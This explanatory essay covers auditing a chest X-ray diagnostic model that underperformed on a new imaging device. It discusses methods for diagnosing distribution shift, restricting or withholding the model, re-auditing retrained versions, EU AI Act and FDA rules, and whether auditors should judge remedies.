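The X-ray model failed its audit because it scored 83% on device C, below the minimum of 87%. The remedy that Freiesleben and Grote name is to train a new model, but the hospital also has quicker options. It can restrict the model to images on which it does well, or reject the model and leave the diagnoses to its radiologists. To choose sensibly, the hospital needs to know why the model did badly on device C, which it can't tell from the score.

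### Two causes of one score

Suppose 60% of the images from the original device show standing patients and 40% come from the bedside. The model is right on 96% of the standing images and 86% of the bedside ones, so its overall accuracy on that device is 92%. The table gives two hypothetical explanations for its 83% accuracy on device C. In the low-dose case, technicians often use a setting that reduces patients' exposure to radiation but makes the images grainier. In the contrast case, they never use that setting, but device C gives every image an unfamiliar contrast.

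| Kind of image | Original device | Device C, low-dose case | Device C, contrast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 60% of images, 96% right | 30% of images, 96% right | 60% of images, 87% right |
| Bedside | 40% of images, 86% right | 40% of images, 86% right | 40% of images, 77% right |
| Low-dose | none | 30% of images, 66% right | none |
| All images | 92% right | 83% right | 83% right |

In the low-dose case, the model still performs as well as before on the kind of images it was trained on. The hospital could stop using the low-dose setting, or the developers could collect low-dose images and train on them. In the contrast case, there are no such images to avoid or collect, so the developers would do better to vary the contrast of their training images.

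Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, devised a way to separate such causes when cases have too many features to sort by hand. Let P be the distribution on the original device and Q the one on device C. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates on the two devices for cases with features x. Comparing these rates makes sense only for cases that occur on both devices, since the original device has no error rate for low-dose images. The method therefore uses a third distribution S, made up of cases that are common on both. The increase in error is then a sum of three parts:

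$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same cases, more errors}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

If p and q are the frequencies of a kind of case under P and Q, its frequency under S is proportional to pq/(p + q). In the low-dose case, S is half standing and half bedside images. The model's error rate is 8% on the original device, 9% on S for images from either device, and 17% on device C. So 1 point of the 9-point increase comes from more hard cases, none from more errors on the same cases, and 8 from unfamiliar cases. In the contrast case, the mix of images is the same on both devices, so all 9 points come from more errors on the same cases.

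S is a constructed distribution, so nobody can collect images from it directly. Cai and colleagues approximate it by training a second classifier to estimate the probability that a case came from each device. Each case from the original device is then weighted by the probability that it came from device C, and each case from device C by the probability that it came from the original device. In the low-dose example, with equal numbers of images from both devices, a standing image has a one in three chance of being from device C and a bedside image has a one in two chance. Weighting by these chances turns the original device's 60:40 mix of standing and bedside images into equal shares, which matches S.

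The result depends on which features the auditor records. In the example she recorded only the kind of image, so "same cases, more errors" includes the effects of every other difference between the devices. The 9 points might come from contrast, or from radiologists who use device C and diagnose by a different standard. Varying the contrast in training would not fix a disagreement among radiologists. Cai and colleagues also concede that the division between more hard cases and unfamiliar cases is partly arbitrary. That division affects the budget because developers can often deal with more hard cases by reweighting existing data, while unfamiliar cases may require new data.

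### From a cause to a remedy

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They trained models on three kinds of skewed data and used the diagnosis to choose a remedy for each.

| Training data | Where the model was used | Main diagnosis | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Same cases, more errors | Add education as a feature | 61%, 70% |
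| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data from all ages | 66%, 73% |
| All ages, but too many aged 25 or under | All ages | Changed mix, with a larger part from more hard cases | Reweight the existing data | 69%, 80% |

People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so two people with the same recorded features were not equally likely to have a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data removed most of the problem, and the researchers did not have to survey enough people in Maryland to train a new model. But they had created these shifts themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. They also report only one remedy for each case. The experiments are evidence that a diagnosis can lead to a remedy that works, though another remedy might have worked better.

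A remedy can also reduce the errors it targets without improving overall performance. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a training method that makes a network's internal representation of images look the same for the old and new data. They used it to train a network on satellite images from before 2013, then tested the network on images from 2016 and later. DANN reduced the errors that came from unfamiliar representations. But images with similar representations more often had different correct answers in the two periods, and DANN did no better overall than ordinary training.

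Even a full description of how the data changed may leave the cause open. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example with a model that predicts Y by multiplying X by a number φ. In one version Y causes X, as an illness causes a shadow on an X-ray, and the average of Y rises from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other version X causes Y, as smoking causes illness, and the average of X rises by the same amount. The model's average squared error changes by

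$$(1-\varphi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

in both versions, although different things happened. Their method therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. An expert has to supply it, because in general nobody can work it out from observed data alone.

Given the graph, Zhang and colleagues divide the drop using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a new scanner alone would lower the model's performance by 5 points, a new labelling standard alone by 2, and both together by 9. The scanner accounts for 5 points if it changes first and 9 − 2 = 7 if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 6 points, which leaves 3 for the labelling standard.

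Putting the old scanner back would gain the hospital 7 points, rather than the 6 attributed to the scanner, because the drop with the old scanner and the new standard would be 2 points. Retraining might recover less, since the new scanner's images may be harder to read even for a model trained on them. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to models that outline lesions in brain scans, and separates changes in scanners from changes in how radiologists draw the outlines. If the radiologists' drawing has changed, the hospital should first decide which standard it wants, because the model may still be drawing outlines the way its developers trained it to.

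Sometimes the fault lies outside the model. A software update might start sending patients' ages in months instead of years, which would make every prediction that uses age less reliable. This fault can be mistaken for a change in the patients themselves. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known answers. They use the results to estimate the model's current performance and how much repairing the data would improve it. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two kinds of change generally improved both estimates. When repairing the data would recover most of the lost performance, fixing the software is a higher priority for the hospital than replacing the model.

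### Restricting the model or withholding it

In the low-dose case, the hospital could keep using the model on device C's other images. The model is right on about 90.3% of them. With 280 of the 400 test images left, the lower bound is 87.4%, just above the floor. But the auditor decided to exclude the low-dose images after seeing the results, so she should test the narrower claim on new images.

The hospital must also be able to enforce the restriction. Device C could record the setting with each image, so that software can send the low-dose images, 30% of the device's total, to a radiologist to read without the model's help. In the contrast case, the hospital can only exclude the whole device.

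When nobody knows which cases cause the failure, the auditor can search for them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method that first checks whether performance has dropped sharply in some subgroup and then looks for the variables that explain the drop. An expert must first set the minimum subgroup size and performance loss worth reporting. Excluding a group of patients denies them whatever benefit the model brings, so the hospital should have a medical reason as well as a statistical one.

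The hospital can instead restrict the model case by case. Owotogbe and colleagues list several measures that act on a model's outputs, such as rejecting uncertain answers, checking answers against additional rules and sending selected cases to a person. These measures leave the model's parameters unchanged, but patients now depend on both the model and the added rule, so the auditor should test them together. She should also report how many cases the rule refers to a radiologist, because a rule that refers nearly every case could pass the audit while saving no work.

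If the hospital can't identify the images the model gets wrong and can't accept the errors, it should withhold the model. This is easier before a purchase than after one, because removing a model disrupts the routines staff have built around it. Cai and colleagues cite a study of a sepsis risk model made by the company Epic, which runs in hundreds of American hospitals. The study found that the model performed "substantially worse" in use than the vendor had claimed. Owotogbe and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance who investigates a problem and who may approve continued use if nobody can fully resolve it. They also want release processes that let organisations return to an earlier version.

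### Why a retrained model needs its own audit

Suppose contrast was the cause, and the developers vary the contrast in training and deliver a new model that scores 90% on device C. The old model passed on devices A and B, but the new model has different parameters and may do worse there. According to *TRACE* (2026), a retrained model's performance on the original population can change unpredictably, even when the correct answer for any given input stays the same. If P is the original population, the quantity to check is

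$$\Delta R = R_P(\text{new model})-R_P(\text{old model})$$

which is positive when the new model makes more errors there. *TRACE* relates this change to several things that developers can measure, including how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the old one's and how far the new training data lie from the old. It combines the two into a score for deciding whether an update may go ahead. Such a score could help developers stop a bad update early, but the hospital's claim is about accuracy, so the auditor still has to measure accuracy on devices A and B.

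A new model can be as accurate as the old one but make different mistakes. If both are 93% accurate on 400 images from device A, each gets 28 wrong. If the two sets of 28 don't overlap, the new model would misdiagnose 28 patients whom the old model diagnosed correctly, and doctors who had learned where the old model tends to fail would check the wrong cases. The auditor can detect this by running both models on the same images and counting the cases where only one of them is right.

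The auditor should test the new model on fresh images, since the developers have already worked with the results on the old ones. Even then, repeated attempts increase the risk of a false pass. If every new model were just below the floor and had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of the first fourteen passed. The auditor can keep the risk over all rounds below 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false pass in the first round and halving it in each later round. Later rounds then need more images, which gives the developers a reason to submit a model only when they expect it to pass.

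Not every change requires repeating the full audit. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as when a model is retrained or a new kind of attack is discovered. One of the practitioners they surveyed warned against reassessing after every minor change. For a software patch, the auditor can run the old and new versions on stored images. If every output is identical, she has good evidence that the old verdict still applies under the conditions those images represent.

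### Models that keep changing

If the developers retrain the model every month on the hospital's latest images, the hospital will already be using the April version by the time an auditor finishes with the March one. So she has to audit the procedure that produces and releases new versions.

Luo and Barber's limit on claims about procedures implies that showing the training always produces good models would take far more data than the hospital has. The auditor can examine the release test instead. If every version must pass a sound test before it reaches patients, a bad month of training delays the next release and the hospital keeps using the previous version. Her audit then covers the choice of test images, the minimum performance required on each device, the rule for releasing a version and the way to return to an earlier one. She should also check that people follow the rule when a version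 fails shortly before a deadline.

Frequent updates increase the number of images each test needs. With a floor of 87% and a 5% risk of a false pass, a version that scores 90% needs 271 images from a device to pass. If the hospital wants to limit the risk to 5% over a year of monthly updates, each test is allowed a twelfth of that risk, and the same score needs 696 images. That is more than 8,000 newly diagnosed images per device each year. Many hospitals would find it more practical to update twice a year.

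The diagnoses used in the test must also remain independent of the model. Suppose radiologists see the model's diagnosis before they write their own and tend to agree with it. If the developers treat the radiologists' diagnoses as correct, they will train the next version to repeat the model's mistakes, and the release test will count those mistakes as correct. Some radiologists therefore have to read the test images without seeing the model's output.

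A model that adjusts its parameters after every patient leaves no time for a release test between updates. The developers could let a copy learn in the background while a fixed version treats patients, and replace the fixed version only when the copy has passed the test. If the model in use keeps updating without tests, the auditor would need a proof that no sequence of patients can push it below the floor, and such proofs are rarely available for large networks.

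### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust throughout their life. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later training. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose. A provider therefore may not lower the floor after seeing the result from device C, but it still chooses the original floor.

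Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a system is substantially modified. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, the article exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that, depending on the system, either the provider carries out the assessment under internal control or an outside organisation called a notified body does so. Under internal control, the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

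These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. After that, a provider that breaks them can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Monthly retraining for the same adult patients could fit into such a plan, but extending the model to children normally would not.

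Both systems therefore let a regulator or assessor approve in advance how a model may be changed. The American system gives an outsider more influence over the standard, because the FDA reviews the manufacturer's criteria for a successful test before it authorises the plan. Under the EU's internal control, no outsider has to approve those criteria beforehand.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. When Buscemi and colleagues wrote, the European standards bodies were still working on the harmonised standards for AI.

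Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will be specific enough. As of 2025, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic and report that it describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no useful model can do. A further part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, was in preparation and should add tests and metrics, but it also covers only neural networks. Because copyright keeps the standards from being freely available, researchers often work with other definitions.

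They propose general standards that would define terms and principles, and more specific ones that would name the risks and suitable tests for a particular field. Providers would add what they have learned to a public collection of methods and benchmarks. A standard for chest X-ray software, for example, could list the devices and patient groups that every test must include. Hospitals would still have to decide how many wrong diagnoses they can accept, but each would no longer have to draw up its own list of test conditions.

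Until such standards exist, assessors have to translate the law into checks themselves. Buscemi and colleagues divide the checks for Article 15 into tests, such as exposing a system to extreme inputs or simulated attacks, and controls, such as confirming that a person can take over when the system fails. Their list makes the Act easier to apply, but many of its entries can be met by carrying out a kind of test or setting up a safeguard, with no set level that the system has to reach. The failed X-ray model could satisfy such an entry, because its developers did test it on device C.

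### Whether auditors should judge remedies

Owotogbe and colleagues give a more detailed list of what an audit should cover. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from a review of 74 publications, and 128 practitioners rated them. Two respondents pointed out that an audited system may depend on models, data or services from other organisations, so the researchers added a 44th requirement that auditors identify these dependencies and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion.

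Under three of the requirements, auditors assess whether an amelioration strategy reduces a robustness problem. MR-5.5 covers changes to the data, such as augmentation, MR-6.5 covers changes to training, such as adversarial training, and MR-7.1 covers measures applied to a model's outputs. Yet Owotogbe and colleagues say that assessing a model is different from improving it, and one of their respondents warned of "a conflation of auditing with engineering".

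The wording of MR-5.5 and MR-6.5 changed during the study, and the final text is that an audit should assess mitigations. In the published list of ratings, both items have "should apply" instead, which would make the auditor do an engineer's work. MR-6.5 received the second-lowest agreement of all 43, at 73%, while MR-7.1, which was already worded as an assessment in the list, received 83%. The ratings of MR-5.5 and MR-6.5 therefore support the final versions only indirectly.

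The survey is also weak evidence about what makes a good audit. The researchers invited 1,720 people and used answers from 128, 57% of whom were aged 18 to 24. Four in ten had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only 42 had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. Overall, 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, but people readily agree that an audit should check data quality or document its findings. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge nobody has yet shown that following the requirements improves an audit.

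There are good reasons to let auditors examine remedies. Some remedies hide a problem without fixing it. If the developers of the X-ray model filter out grainy images before testing, the score on device C rises even though technicians still produce grainy images. An auditor who examines only the new score could miss this. She also needs to know what the developers changed so that she can decide which old results to recheck. If a model keeps changing, a remedy that worked by luck may fail at the next update.

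But judging whether a remedy works takes different evidence from judging whether a model passes. To attribute the new model's gain on device C to the varied contrast, the auditor would need to compare several models trained with it and several trained without it. If MR-6.5 requires such a study every time, audits will become much more expensive without making the verdict on the delivered model any more certain.

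The stronger objection to auditors recommending fixes is that it can compromise their independence. An auditor who recommends varying the contrast of the training images will later have to judge a model built on her advice, and a second failure would reflect badly on her. If her firm also sells the repair work, it earns money when she fails a model. Specific advice can also reveal what is in the test set, and developers could then fit the new model to it.

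Owotogbe and colleagues allow auditors to be external or internal. External auditors are more separate from the developers, while internal ones may know the system better. In either case, under the researchers' independence requirement, an audit must state who chose the auditor, who pays her and whether she helped to build or run the system. The researchers likewise disclose that their study received funding from Deloitte, a firm that sells audits and consulting, and say that Deloitte had no part in the design or analysis.

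A reasonable division of work is for the auditor to report where the model failed, in enough detail to guide the search for a cause, and for the developers to choose the remedy and supply evidence that it works. The auditor can check that evidence for filtered test data, missing comparisons and signs that the remedy harms other patients, but she should not design the remedy. If the only person at a small hospital with the necessary skills has helped with the repair, someone else should carry out the next audit.
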